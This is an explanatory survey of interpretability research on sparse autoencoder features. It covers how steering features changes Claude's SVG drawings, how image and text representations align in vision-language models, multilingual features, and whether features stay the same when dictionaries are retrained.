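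Four lines of code drew the dog's eyes and pupils. When the researchers rearranged these lines, the "eyes" feature stopped responding only to the circle they had moved to the very top. It still responded to the others because they came after the first shape, an ellipse for the torso. In the rearranged versions, the ears and nose also activated the feature to some extent. Tarng and colleagues compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds or in a bowl of cereal.

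The clearest mistake involved a feature for the mouth and lips. In the original drawing, it was most active on the left jowl, a curve that forms part of the mouth. It was slightly active at the start of the code for the tail, which is also a curve, but became inactive once the coordinates began. So the feature could distinguish a tail from a mouth by shape or position.

The researchers then moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code. The feature was now most active on the dog's red collar, and stayed active through the collar's whole definition and on to the bell. The collar is a red rounded rectangle, which could easily be a mouth in another drawing. It was also near the eyes, both in the picture and in the code. The researchers didn't test which of these mattered. One way to find out would be to make the collar blue without moving it.

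This is a failure of specificity, since the feature was strongly active on the collar, which is not a mouth. But a feature that had merely memorised this kind of drawing would not be expected to switch to the collar, so this one seems to respond to whatever looks most like a mouth given the code so far.

Sonnet may still have recognised the collar, though, since other features could have represented it correctly. The researchers don't report asking the model what the red shape was. *SVGenius* (2025) tests models with multiple-choice questions about the colours, shapes and spatial relationships in a piece of SVG code. Recording the features while a model answers such questions would show whether it gives a wrong answer when the feature is wrong.

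Tarng and colleagues also used a person's drawing of a dog, to check that the results weren't limited to drawings by Claude. They found similar features for its eyes, mouth, legs and head, but at first none for its nose. The artist had put the nose before the eyes in the code. Once the researchers moved it after the eyes, a nose feature became active.

Another drawing showed a pelican riding a bicycle, which the programmer Simon Willison popularised as a test of how well models draw. Features for wheels, feet and a tail were active on the matching shapes, and one for soft or fluffy textures was active on the wings.

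### From a smile to a frown

A feature that responds to a smile in a drawing might not affect how the model draws one. To test this, Tarng and colleagues gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a yellow smiley and asked it for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew nearly the same face, with the mouth slightly lower.

They then steered a feature they call "say smile" in the negative direction, and the model drew a frown. About halfway between the smile and the frown, it drew a neutral face with a straight mouth. Lowering the same feature also turned the ASCII face's smile into a frown.

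In SVG, a change like this can come down to a single number. The mouth in the example is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60), and a control point at (50, 80) pulls its middle down. (Heights count from the top of the image, so larger numbers are lower.) The height of the curve's middle is

(60 + 2 × 80 + 60) / 4 = 70

which is 10 units below the ends, so the face smiles. With the control point at height 60, the middle is also at 60 and the mouth is straight. At 40, the middle rises to 50 and the face frowns. The model was free to choose other coordinates, but this shows how small the change in the code can be.

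Turning up a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle to a face, and turning up a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles. Another face became a unicorn. The cat and wrinkle drawings kept the bold colours and round shapes of the example.

The researchers found these features by looking for activations on plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. The features therefore influenced output quite unlike the text used to find them.

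The neutral face is also a good sign, because steering that merely disrupted the model would more likely have produced broken code than a mouth halfway between a smile and a frown. But these are selected successes, and Tarng and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features. They also don't compare their steering strengths with the features' ordinary activations, or set "say smile" to zero to test whether the model needs it to draw a smile.

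### Detecting a concept and producing it

The features that worked best for steering were what Tarng and colleagues call "motor" features, which mainly make the model more likely to write words for a concept. They distinguish these from perceptual features, which are active on input related to the concept. The motor feature "say smile" is active in ordinary text on tokens that often come just before "smile", and on the ASCII face it was active just before the mouth.

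Arad and colleagues had made a similar distinction in Gemma, where choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering. The reason may be that a perceptual feature represents something already in the text, while a motor feature represents something still to come. Turning up a perceptual "eyes" feature would then indicate that the model had just drawn an eye, which would do little to make it draw another.

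It is less obvious why a feature that promotes the word "smile" would affect a drawing. The code for the mouth is mostly numbers, and making one word less likely would not change them. The feature must also act through later layers, which turn a smile into a word in prose and into coordinates in SVG. Tarng and colleagues do not explain how this happens or establish whether the model has an internal picture of the face before it draws.

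If that is right, the feature's immediate effect on the next token has to vary with the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that such variation is normal. They removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many different contexts and recorded how the logits changed each time:

change = logits without the feature − logits with it

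If a feature always promoted the same words, these changes would all point in about the same direction. They rarely did in any of the three types of sparse autoencoder tested. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features that help with operations like copying a word, but even their effects usually involved several directions. So a frown in two drawings is a poor basis for predicting what the "say smile" feature would do elsewhere.

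*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the drawing study, examines features that look alike but differ in their influence. It describes two features for the colour green that promote similar words and are active on similar text, including the question of what colour grass is. Turning one down changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while turning the other down had no effect.

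The second feature was linked to later features for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and turned this feature down, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A feature that has no effect on one task may therefore matter for another. For example, the "eyes" feature might do little for drawing but still affect how the model answers a question about a drawing.

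Goel and colleagues also tested how well one can predict which feature will steer. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. They scored the position of the right one as

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. With only the text that activates each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes barely helped, at 0.446. Adding the later features it connects to, instead of those words, brought the score to 0.381, and using all three kinds of information brought it to 0.355.

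Tarng and colleagues also recognise motor features by the words those features promote, so the motor label may be a weak guide to which features will steer. However, Goel and colleagues deliberately grouped features that promote similar words, which made the words less useful for telling those features apart than they would be for telling an ordinary "eyes" feature from a "say eyes" feature.

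## Images and words in vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model attached to a separate network trained on images. Photographs reach the language model through this network, unlike drawings in SVG code, which it reads as text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on photographs of the bridge, even though the dictionary containing it was trained only on text. With open models, researchers can look for the layer where such matches between images and words appear and test whether they affect what the model writes.

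### From pixels to image tokens

The common design has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and the language model. The vision encoder, usually a transformer, cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each one. The projector turns each of these into a vector of the length that the language model uses. The simplest projector is a single matrix W and an offset b:

t = Wv + b

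Here v is the encoder's vector for a patch and t is the resulting image token. The language model receives the image tokens and the word vectors in a single sequence, and both pass through the same layers.

Gemma 3 4B resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches (64 × 64), and condenses these into 256 image tokens. Each image token can draw information from the image tokens before and after it. The order of the parts therefore matters less than in SVG code, where Sonnet's nose feature did not activate on a dog's nose that came before the eyes.

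An image token doesn't correspond to any word. The projector is trained to help the model write the right answer, and image tokens could do that without resembling word vectors. They might keep their own format through most of the layers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues reported early evidence of a conversion inside the language model, where they found neurons that turn image content into words. The CLIP neurons that respond to both pictures and written names are at an earlier stage, in an image encoder.

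### Text features on image tokens

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which image tokens begin to activate the same features as text. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B with a linear projector and trained only the projector, first on 595,000 captioned pictures and then on 665,000 instruction-answer examples. Because the language model did not change, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) already trained on its text activations still matched it exactly.

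They ran those SAEs on the image tokens at every layer and measured three things:

- the reconstruction error, which is low if text features can account for the image tokens
- the share of features active, which should be about as small as it is for text
- how often a strongly active feature had a description that matched the picture

For the third measure, they discarded very common features, took the three that activated most strongly on each picture, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. They used 1,000 examples for this measure and 5,000 for the other two.

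All three measures converged at about layer 18 of 26. Before that, the text SAEs reconstructed the image tokens poorly and needed many features. GPT-4o checked whether any of three descriptions fit, which is a fairly lenient test, but it applied the same test at every layer, so the leniency can't explain the steep rise in the match rate in later layers.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that early layers are misaligned with the vision encoder's output. That is true of the features in the text SAEs, but the early layers could still be converting image tokens into a form that the later layers can use. SAEs trained on text would have no features for the intermediate steps.

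The result is easier to interpret because the language model was frozen and so could not learn special features for images. In most vision-language models, by contrast, the language model is trained further on images. This system was also less capable. On a test of identifying whether an object is in a picture, it scored 72.6%, compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was trained on images.

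The late match may not be general either. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with more language models. Image tokens in Gemma again came to resemble text in the later layers, but those in Llama 3.1 8B never did. Llama's SAEs also differ from Gemma's, so it isn't clear whether the language model or the SAEs caused the different result.

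### Tracing an image of Mars

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B, the model Qian and Scherrer used to study the choice of output language. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer on a mixture of text and captioned pictures, so the transcoders' features, unlike those in the text SAEs, could specialise in images.

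Features active on image tokens are harder to describe than features active on words. For each image feature, Yang and colleagues collected the pictures that activated it most and maps of the areas the vision encoder had attended to. These maps were often noisy. When they traced a picture of a sea otter, running the features on 30 more pictures of sea otters helped. People then grouped the features by hand.

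Most features in the earlier layers responded to either images or words, but not both. Features that combined a visual concept with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. That is 59% of the way through the model, slightly earlier than the 69% in the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things in different models.

Even simple arithmetic seemed to happen partly in visual features. When the picture showed "1+2", the middle layers contained visual features for the numeral 3, which was not in the picture. Yang and colleagues caution that they could not distinguish features that carry out the calculation from features that represent its result.

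A picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, although neither the picture nor the prompt included a shuttle. They interpret this as a visual association that does not depend on meaning. But Mars and space shuttles are also related in meaning, and people write about them together. The same problem affects their example of high-layer features that respond to sea otters, seals and beavers. These animals look alike, but they are also all mammals that live partly in water. A better test would use two things that look alike but have nothing else in common.

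To test whether these features influence the output, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". In the middle layers, they suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on visual features they had found using a picture of Earth. The later features and the output then changed to match Earth.

The visual features therefore affect which planet the model names. But the new features came from another picture, so the experiment doesn't show that pictures and text share them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues took features from an English prompt and inserted them into a French one. An equivalent test here would insert features from a written sentence about Earth while the model processes the picture of Mars. Yang and colleagues made their changes in the copy of the model that runs on transcoders, and they judged the results by inspection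 instead of measuring a success rate.

Links between visual features and words can also cause mistakes. The model tends to answer "five" when shown a hand with six fingers. Yang and colleagues found that features for hands strongly activated features for "five", which overwhelmed the features that had counted the fingers.

### One concept, two directions

A feature that is active on both pictures and text may not prove that the model represents the concept in the same way in both. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, which studies CLIP and three similar models: MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2.

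Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together in these models, but the image vectors and the text vectors still occupy separate regions of the shared space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. A photograph of a baseball game and its caption are closer together than a random photograph and caption, but they are still some distance apart. Lee and colleagues asked whether individual concepts also have different directions in the two regions.

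Their test had three steps:

1. They trained one SAE on the image vectors and another on the text vectors, with 8,192 features each.
2. For every pair of one image feature and one text feature, they computed how closely the two activations were correlated across photographs and their captions. A high correlation suggests that the features represent the same concept.
3. They computed the cosine distance between the two features' directions, φ for the image feature and ψ for the text feature:

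distance = 1 − cos(φ, ψ)

Identical directions have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones a distance of about 1. In all four models, more strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer together, but even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 did not cluster near a distance of 0. CLIP has an image feature and a text feature for baseball with a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair for policemen has a distance of 0.50, or about 60 degrees. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

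Some of this distance may come from the method, because even two dictionaries trained on the same images would not match perfectly. Measuring the distance between matched features in two such dictionaries would show how much of the 0.42 is due to the difference between images and text.

Directions 55 degrees apart still overlap a good deal. The cosine in the baseball example is 0.58, so a concept present in a photograph at strength 10 along the image direction measures 5.8 along the text direction. A feature learned from text could therefore be clearly active on photographs even if the model represented the concept along a different direction in images. This could also be true of the bridge feature in Sonnet, whose activity on photographs shows that the text and image directions overlap, but not that they are identical.

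### What the modality gap proves

Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that the gap between whole vectors implies a gap between features. They write an image vector x and the vector y of its caption as sums over the same concepts:

x = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + … + zₙφₙ

y = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + … + zₙψₙ

Here zᵢ is the strength of concept i, assumed to be equal in the picture and the caption. If every concept had the same direction in both, x and y would be identical and their cosine similarity would be 1. In real models the similarity is lower, so at least one concept must have a different direction in each.

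The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumption. A caption usually leaves out most of what is in a picture. The models might also encode whether each vector comes from an image or a text, separately from its content. Suppose that the first number in a vector represents baseball, the second marks images and the third marks text. A picture of baseball could then be (1, 0.5, 0) and its caption (1, 0, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so there is a gap between them even though baseball has the same direction in both.

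The measured distances are therefore better evidence than the proof. The SAEs in those experiments include a learned constant vector that can absorb a marker shared by all images, so such a marker probably doesn't explain the distances.

This may result from training, which raises the similarity of matching pairs. Concepts that appear often contribute more to that similarity than rare ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that frequent concepts may therefore become more closely aligned, while rarer ones keep separate directions.

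### Why a shared dictionary splits concepts

Earlier researchers had noticed that an SAE trained on images and text together often has one feature for a concept in pictures and another for the same concept in text. Lee and colleagues show that training for accurate reconstruction should produce this split when the concept has different directions in images and text. If the dictionary is large enough, using a separate feature for each direction leaves less error than using one shared feature.

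The cost of sharing is easy to calculate. If φ and ψ have length 1 and a dot product of ρ, the best single direction lies halfway between them, and it misses this fraction of each one's squared length:

(1 − ρ) / 2

The loss is 21% for the baseball features, which have ρ = 0.58. Some training methods add a term that rewards shared features despite this loss.

Lee and colleagues instead trained separate SAEs, then matched their features by correlation. To test the matching, they represented photographs and captions only by their active features and used these to find the right caption for each photograph. The right caption ranked first in 16.0% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the best single-dictionary method. Before matching, the score was 0.0%, because features in separate dictionaries are numbered arbitrarily.

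Forced sharing did better, though, at sorting pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with 26.6% correct compared with 25.1%. In a larger CLIP model, the scores were 45.0% and 35.9%, again in favor of forced sharing. The evidence about which dictionary is more useful is less clear than the reconstruction results.

Lee and colleagues also changed the vectors of real photographs. For each of 80 kinds of object, they used captions to find a text feature, looked up the matching image feature, and added that feature's direction to the vectors of 100 photographs without the object. They then searched for the nearest other photographs, and the results contained the object more often than results obtained with features from a single dictionary. Researchers can therefore use a concept found in text to steer an image vector, after replacing the text direction with the matching image direction.

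These results concern CLIP-type models, in which images and text never share a layer. In a model such as LLaVA, image and text tokens pass through dozens of layers together, and those layers could bring the two directions closer. Lee and colleagues list this as a question for future work. One could test this by training separate SAEs on the image tokens and text tokens at each layer of the language model and measuring the distance between matched features.

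### Neighbourhoods instead of directions

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, studied the language-model layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, but they used regions of the activation space instead of SAE features. Their method describes an activation x as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of neighbourhood k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which activations vary around that centre, and z gives the position along them. They fitted 8,192 neighbourhoods to each layer, using similar numbers of image and text tokens.

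They call a neighbourhood mixed if neither images nor text account for 80% or more of its tokens. The number of mixed neighbourhoods depended on the layer and the model:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

In LLaVA, images and text come together late, much as they do in the models that Venhoff and Yang studied. Qwen3-VL instead mixes them early, separates them again and then mixes them slightly more near the output. Kachko and colleagues connect this pattern with Qwen3-VL's design, which feeds information from several levels of the vision encoder directly into several early layers, while LLaVA inserts image tokens only at the start.

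A language model wrote specific labels for some mixed neighbourhoods. One neighbourhood in LLaVA contained pictures and text about rockets and launches, and one in Qwen3-VL was about polar bears. The researchers selected these examples with an automated procedure, so the examples may not be typical.

Fewer than 6% of the neighbourhoods were mixed in any layer tested. This is compatible with the finding that text features describe image tokens well in later layers, because a neighbourhood depends on the whole vector, including anything that marks it as an image. In the baseball example with three numbers, the picture and the caption share a direction for baseball but could still belong to separate neighbourhoods. Many text tokens, such as "of" and "the", also have no visual counterpart to mix with.

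Kachko and colleagues then tested whether the neighbourhoods help to match inputs with the same meaning. They used 1,000 ImageNet categories, each represented by a photograph, a picture of its written name and the name as typed text. They described each input by the neighbourhoods it belonged to and its position within them, then searched for the closest match. At layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, this method matched photographs with pictures of names correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% for raw activations. Comparing raw activations can miss much of the content that inputs share. In some middle layers, it found the right match less than 1% of the time, while the neighbourhood description still found it more than 27% of the time.

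LLaVA's accuracy stayed below 5% when matching photographs with images of written names. This is surprising because its image tokens come from a CLIP encoder, and CLIP has neurons that respond to both kinds of image. However, a few such neurons do not guarantee that the full representations of a photograph and a written name are similar.

### Asking a model what it sees in a blank image

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach and colleagues changed a language model's answer by steering SAE features in the vision encoder. Kravets and colleagues say this approach disturbs the rest of the scene less than steering with a difference between average activations.

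In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used this kind of intervention to label features. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To label a feature, they gave the model a plain white picture, added the feature's direction at every position in a middle layer of the encoder, and prompted the language model to describe the picture. A feature that represents branches, for example, should lead the model to describe branches.

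To check a description, they had an image generator make pictures from it and compared these with random photographs. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared it with the usual method, in which the model describes the five pictures that activate the feature most, with the active area either cut out or highlighted by a heat map:

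| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white picture | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five pictures, cut out | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top five pictures, heat map | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five pictures, cut out, with steering | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Top five pictures, heat map, with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone was the weakest method, but it worked much better than adding random vectors of the same length or the directions of other features. The descriptions therefore depended on the particular feature, not just on the prompt or how the model tends to respond to anything unusual.

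Steering also avoided a mistake that the usual method makes when the model describes a feature from the pictures that most activate it. For one feature, those pictures showed birds on branches, and the model described the feature as a bird perched among blossoms. When the researchers steered the feature on a white picture, the model described thin, tangled branches with berries. The first description included a bird only because birds often appeared with the branches, and the white picture contained no bird.

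The last two rows of the table are from steering experiments on real photographs. Ferrando and colleagues increased a feature's activation on photographs that already activated it, and this made the model's descriptions more accurate. The result supports the idea that the language model uses the added direction even when a photograph provides plenty of other information.

Gemma's descriptions of features improved as its language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. The vision encoder stays frozen while the language model learns to use it, so the larger model probably gave better descriptions of much the same features. A poor description may therefore reflect the language model's limits as well as an unclear feature.

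These experiments show that a visual feature can determine which words a model writes, but not that the feature is cross-modal, because no typed text passes through the vision encoder. The projector and the layers after it must link the visual concept to its name.

### Steering image tokens towards text

Kachko and colleagues intervened after the projector, where image and text tokens share the same layers. They moved activations part of the way towards the centre of a neighbourhood:

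x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

With α = 0.3, for example, the new vector is 70% the old activation and 30% the centre. The researchers could change the image tokens, the text tokens or both, moving them towards neighbourhoods of mostly image tokens or mostly text tokens.

For each model and layer, they chose 50 neighbourhoods of each kind. When they changed only image tokens, they gave the model a plain grey picture and the prompt "Describe the image:". When they changed only text tokens, the prompt was "I think that". A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C) and from 0 to 2 for fluency (F), and they averaged each rating over eight outputs. The score is the harmonic mean:

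score = 2CF / (C + F)

This penalises an imbalance between the two. If C is 2 and F is 0.25, the score is only 0.44, although the ordinary average would be 1.13. They tried 15 values of α, kept the best score for each neighbourhood, and reported the median. At layer 8 of LLaVA, the results were:

| Tokens changed | Neighbourhood's main content | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Image | images | 1.307 |
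| Image | text | 1.244 |
| Text | images | 0.921 |

Moving image tokens towards text neighbourhoods worked almost as well as moving them towards image neighbourhoods. Moving text tokens towards image neighbourhoods had a weaker but still clear effect. The scores combine ratings for concept and fluency, so they are not success rates. A score of 1.244 could mean about 1.24 for both, or a perfect 2 for concept and 0.9 for fluency. Choosing the best α for each neighbourhood makes the scores higher than a single fixed setting would.

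The researchers chose the best strength for the other methods in the same way, but those methods did much worse. When they shifted image tokens towards image concepts, a difference between average activations scored 0.094 and features from an SAE for images and text scored 0.227. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the average activations came from written sentences and the SAE was tested on its own concepts. People who rated 80 outputs also preferred the neighbourhood method to these two, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the language model's (rank correlation of 0.73).

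LLaVA had no mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8, so the experiment moved image tokens into regions that normally contain mostly text. The later layers could still use the moved tokens, which suggests that those layers can read a concept from either region, wherever in the sequence it occurs.

However, α could be as high as 0.8, which leaves only a fifth of the original activation and comes close to replacing the picture with something like a word. The model can read a word in a picture's place, but this doesn't show that it represents real pictures in the same way. The grey picture also had no content to compete with the new concept. Repeating the experiment with photographs, and reporting how low α can go before the effect disappears, would show more about how the model normally works.

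### Building the alignment in

Kravets and colleagues did use real photographs, in a model that they had trained to express images in text features. Like Venhoff and colleagues, they trained a projector between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model, but they added a term to the loss:

loss = error in the written answer + ‖SAE(t) − t‖²

Here t is the activation at an image token, and the second term is averaged over image tokens and a chosen set of layers. This term penalises the projector for producing image tokens that the text SAE cannot reconstruct. With it, the text features described the image tokens well from the start, in Llama as well as in Gemma. The share of strongly active features that matched the picture more than tripled on average.

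The new term doesn't account for meaning, so a projector could satisfy it with the wrong features. The higher match rate is evidence that this did not happen. Gemma 2 2B's general performance became slightly worse, while Llama 3.1 8B improved on most tests.

The vision encoder strongly affected where in the picture the features were active. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most activated a feature such as "cat" was inside the box people had drawn around the cat. For Gemma 2 2B, the token was inside the box in 92.7% of cases with the encoder DINOv2 but only 20.1% with CLIP. With CLIP, a "cat" feature could be active on a patch of background because CLIP's training rewards a summary of the whole picture. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP and took the strongest features from anywhere in the picture, so their match rate did not depend on location.

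Because DINOv2 kept features in the right place, Kravets and colleagues could edit one object at a time. To remove a dog, they subtracted the "dog" direction of the text SAE from the tokens that covered it:

t′ = t − βd

This ablates the feature if β equals the feature's activation. To replace the dog, they added the direction for another concept to the same tokens. In their example, the model then describes a running cat instead of a running dog, while the rest of the scene stays the same. They report that their method improves on the best methods that steer the vision encoder by 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them.

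This experiment changed a feature learned from text while a model described a photograph, a kind of test that the bridge feature lacks. But the training loss had required image tokens to fit the text SAE, so the result shows that a language model can work with pictures expressed in text features, but not that other vision-language models represent pictures this way.

Neither Sonnet nor the model built by Venhoff and colleagues was trained to make image tokens fit a text dictionary, so the matches found in them are better evidence of what ordinary training produces. Repeating the same subtraction in such a model, using photographs of dogs and a β close to the feature's normal activation, would test whether the model also uses those features to recognise what is in a picture.

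## What a shared feature does and does not show about abstraction

When researchers call a feature multilingual or multimodal, they often mean to suggest something about the model. They suggest that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge itself, and not just an English name, a Chinese name and the look of two red towers. A representation is abstract in this sense if it stands for the concept whatever form the input takes. The argument from shared features to abstraction has three premises:

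1. One feature responds to the concept in many forms.
2. The feature belongs to the model, and not only to the dictionary that researchers trained on it.
3. Later layers use the feature in the same way whatever the form.

If all three hold, the model represents the concept abstractly, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, the six Wikipedia sentences about the bridge test only whether the feature responds.

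### Full stops in six languages

A feature can respond in many languages without representing a concept like a bridge. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that models share when they reason in different languages. They gave five small models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families the same school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 to 202. They trained SAEs on the activations at several layers, with 128 features active on each token.

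To see what the shared features represented, the study examined one layer from each of four models and ranked the features active in at least four languages on the last token before the answer. The nine features it lists all mark the structure of a solution, not its mathematics. Six are active on punctuation at the end of the reasoning, such as the full stop after "29". Two mark the start of a step or a change of format. The ninth is active on the verb that introduces the answer ("ist" in German, "es" in Spanish).

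The choice of token partly explains this result. A full stop or a phrase like "the answer is" usually comes just before an answer, so features for those will rank highest. An audit of tokens in the middle of a solution might have found features for quantities or for subtraction. The verb feature is also abstract in a sense, because it responds to a word's role regardless of its spelling.

Counting the languages a feature responds to can't show that it represents a concept. A feature for full stops would get a perfect 1 on Harrasse and colleagues' measure of how multilingual a feature is, provided it was equally active in all five of their languages.

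Bogdanov and Huang found that between 87% and 96% of Gemma 3 4B's active features were the same in two languages, in every layer they tested. But they report about as much overlap when the two texts solve different problems, so most of it has little to do with the problem. Their dictionaries may exaggerate the overlap, because the one for each layer had only 10,240 features and was trained only on solutions to these problems, which all look rather alike.

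To show that a feature responds to a concept, researchers have to vary both the content and the form of the inputs and look for strong activations.

### Training the same dictionary twice

An SAE starts from random numbers, and training adjusts them. If the features it finds belong to the model, a second SAE that starts from different random numbers should find them too.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting point (the seed). An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions.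 Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

Only 42% of the features passed, compared with 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the small model, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

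A feature can have a clear meaning even if it has no match in a second dictionary. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. It was paired with the closest feature in the second dictionary, which responded to fragments of longer words. Clear examples therefore don't guarantee that a feature would appear in another dictionary.

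How much the features overlap between training seeds depends on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work of this kind used smaller dictionaries and the plain ReLU design, which they also found to be more stable than top-k. Sonnet's dictionaries use the ReLU design too. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and the dictionary with the bridge feature has 34 million features. It is unknown which effect is stronger at that size. The bridge feature's concept is common and clear, and features of that kind tend to recur across seeds.

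### Unstable features in stable regions

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial reply. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, and asked of each feature how often it came back:

reappearance rate = other SAEs with a matching feature ÷ 95

A match again meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, though here only between decoder directions. About 52% of features had a rate of 0.95 or more, and about 10% had a rate of 0.05 or less.

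Deleting some of the stable features from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The ratio was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features used the word "substring" more often (38.9%, versus 11.3% for stable features), while descriptions of stable features used "phrase" more often (32.0%, versus 4.1% for unstable ones). A feature for a concept in several languages would presumably be more like the stable group, but this is a guess because GPT-2's text was mostly English.

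The unstable features had different directions from run to run but lay in much the same region of the activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. A toy example shows how this can happen. The researchers built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, because many sets of directions describe such a crowded plane about equally well.

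Whether a feature appears multilingual could depend on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used to find it. Suppose a model represents the bridge with slightly different vectors in English and Korean. One SAE might cover both with a single feature, while another might use one feature for each language. A researcher using the first SAE would report a multilingual feature and a researcher using the second would not, although they had studied the same model. It would be safer to attribute the region containing both vectors to the model than to attribute either set of features to it.

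Bogdanov and Huang show how much the choice of SAE can affect the measured overlap between languages. For each layer, they trained a second SAE with an extra loss term that rewarded similar features for texts that solve the same problem, in any language. At layer 20 of Phi-3 mini, the share of active features that two languages had in common rose from 16% to 39%, although the model itself had not changed.

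### More data helps, up to a point

SAE dictionaries may differ only because researchers stop training them too soon. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched those from the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the large run's much earlier. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's activations almost as well as another while using mostly different features.

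Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such dictionaries will agree, given enough data, if certain conditions hold. Two demanding conditions are that training approaches the best possible dictionary and that every best dictionary contains the same directions. Real dictionaries probably fail at least one of these for some features. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

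### Features of a model that has learned nothing

Interpretable features may not even require a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies have learned nothing and can't write a sentence.

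For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for the trained and random versions were similar. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a repeated word got a different vector each time. The scores fell to nearly chance.

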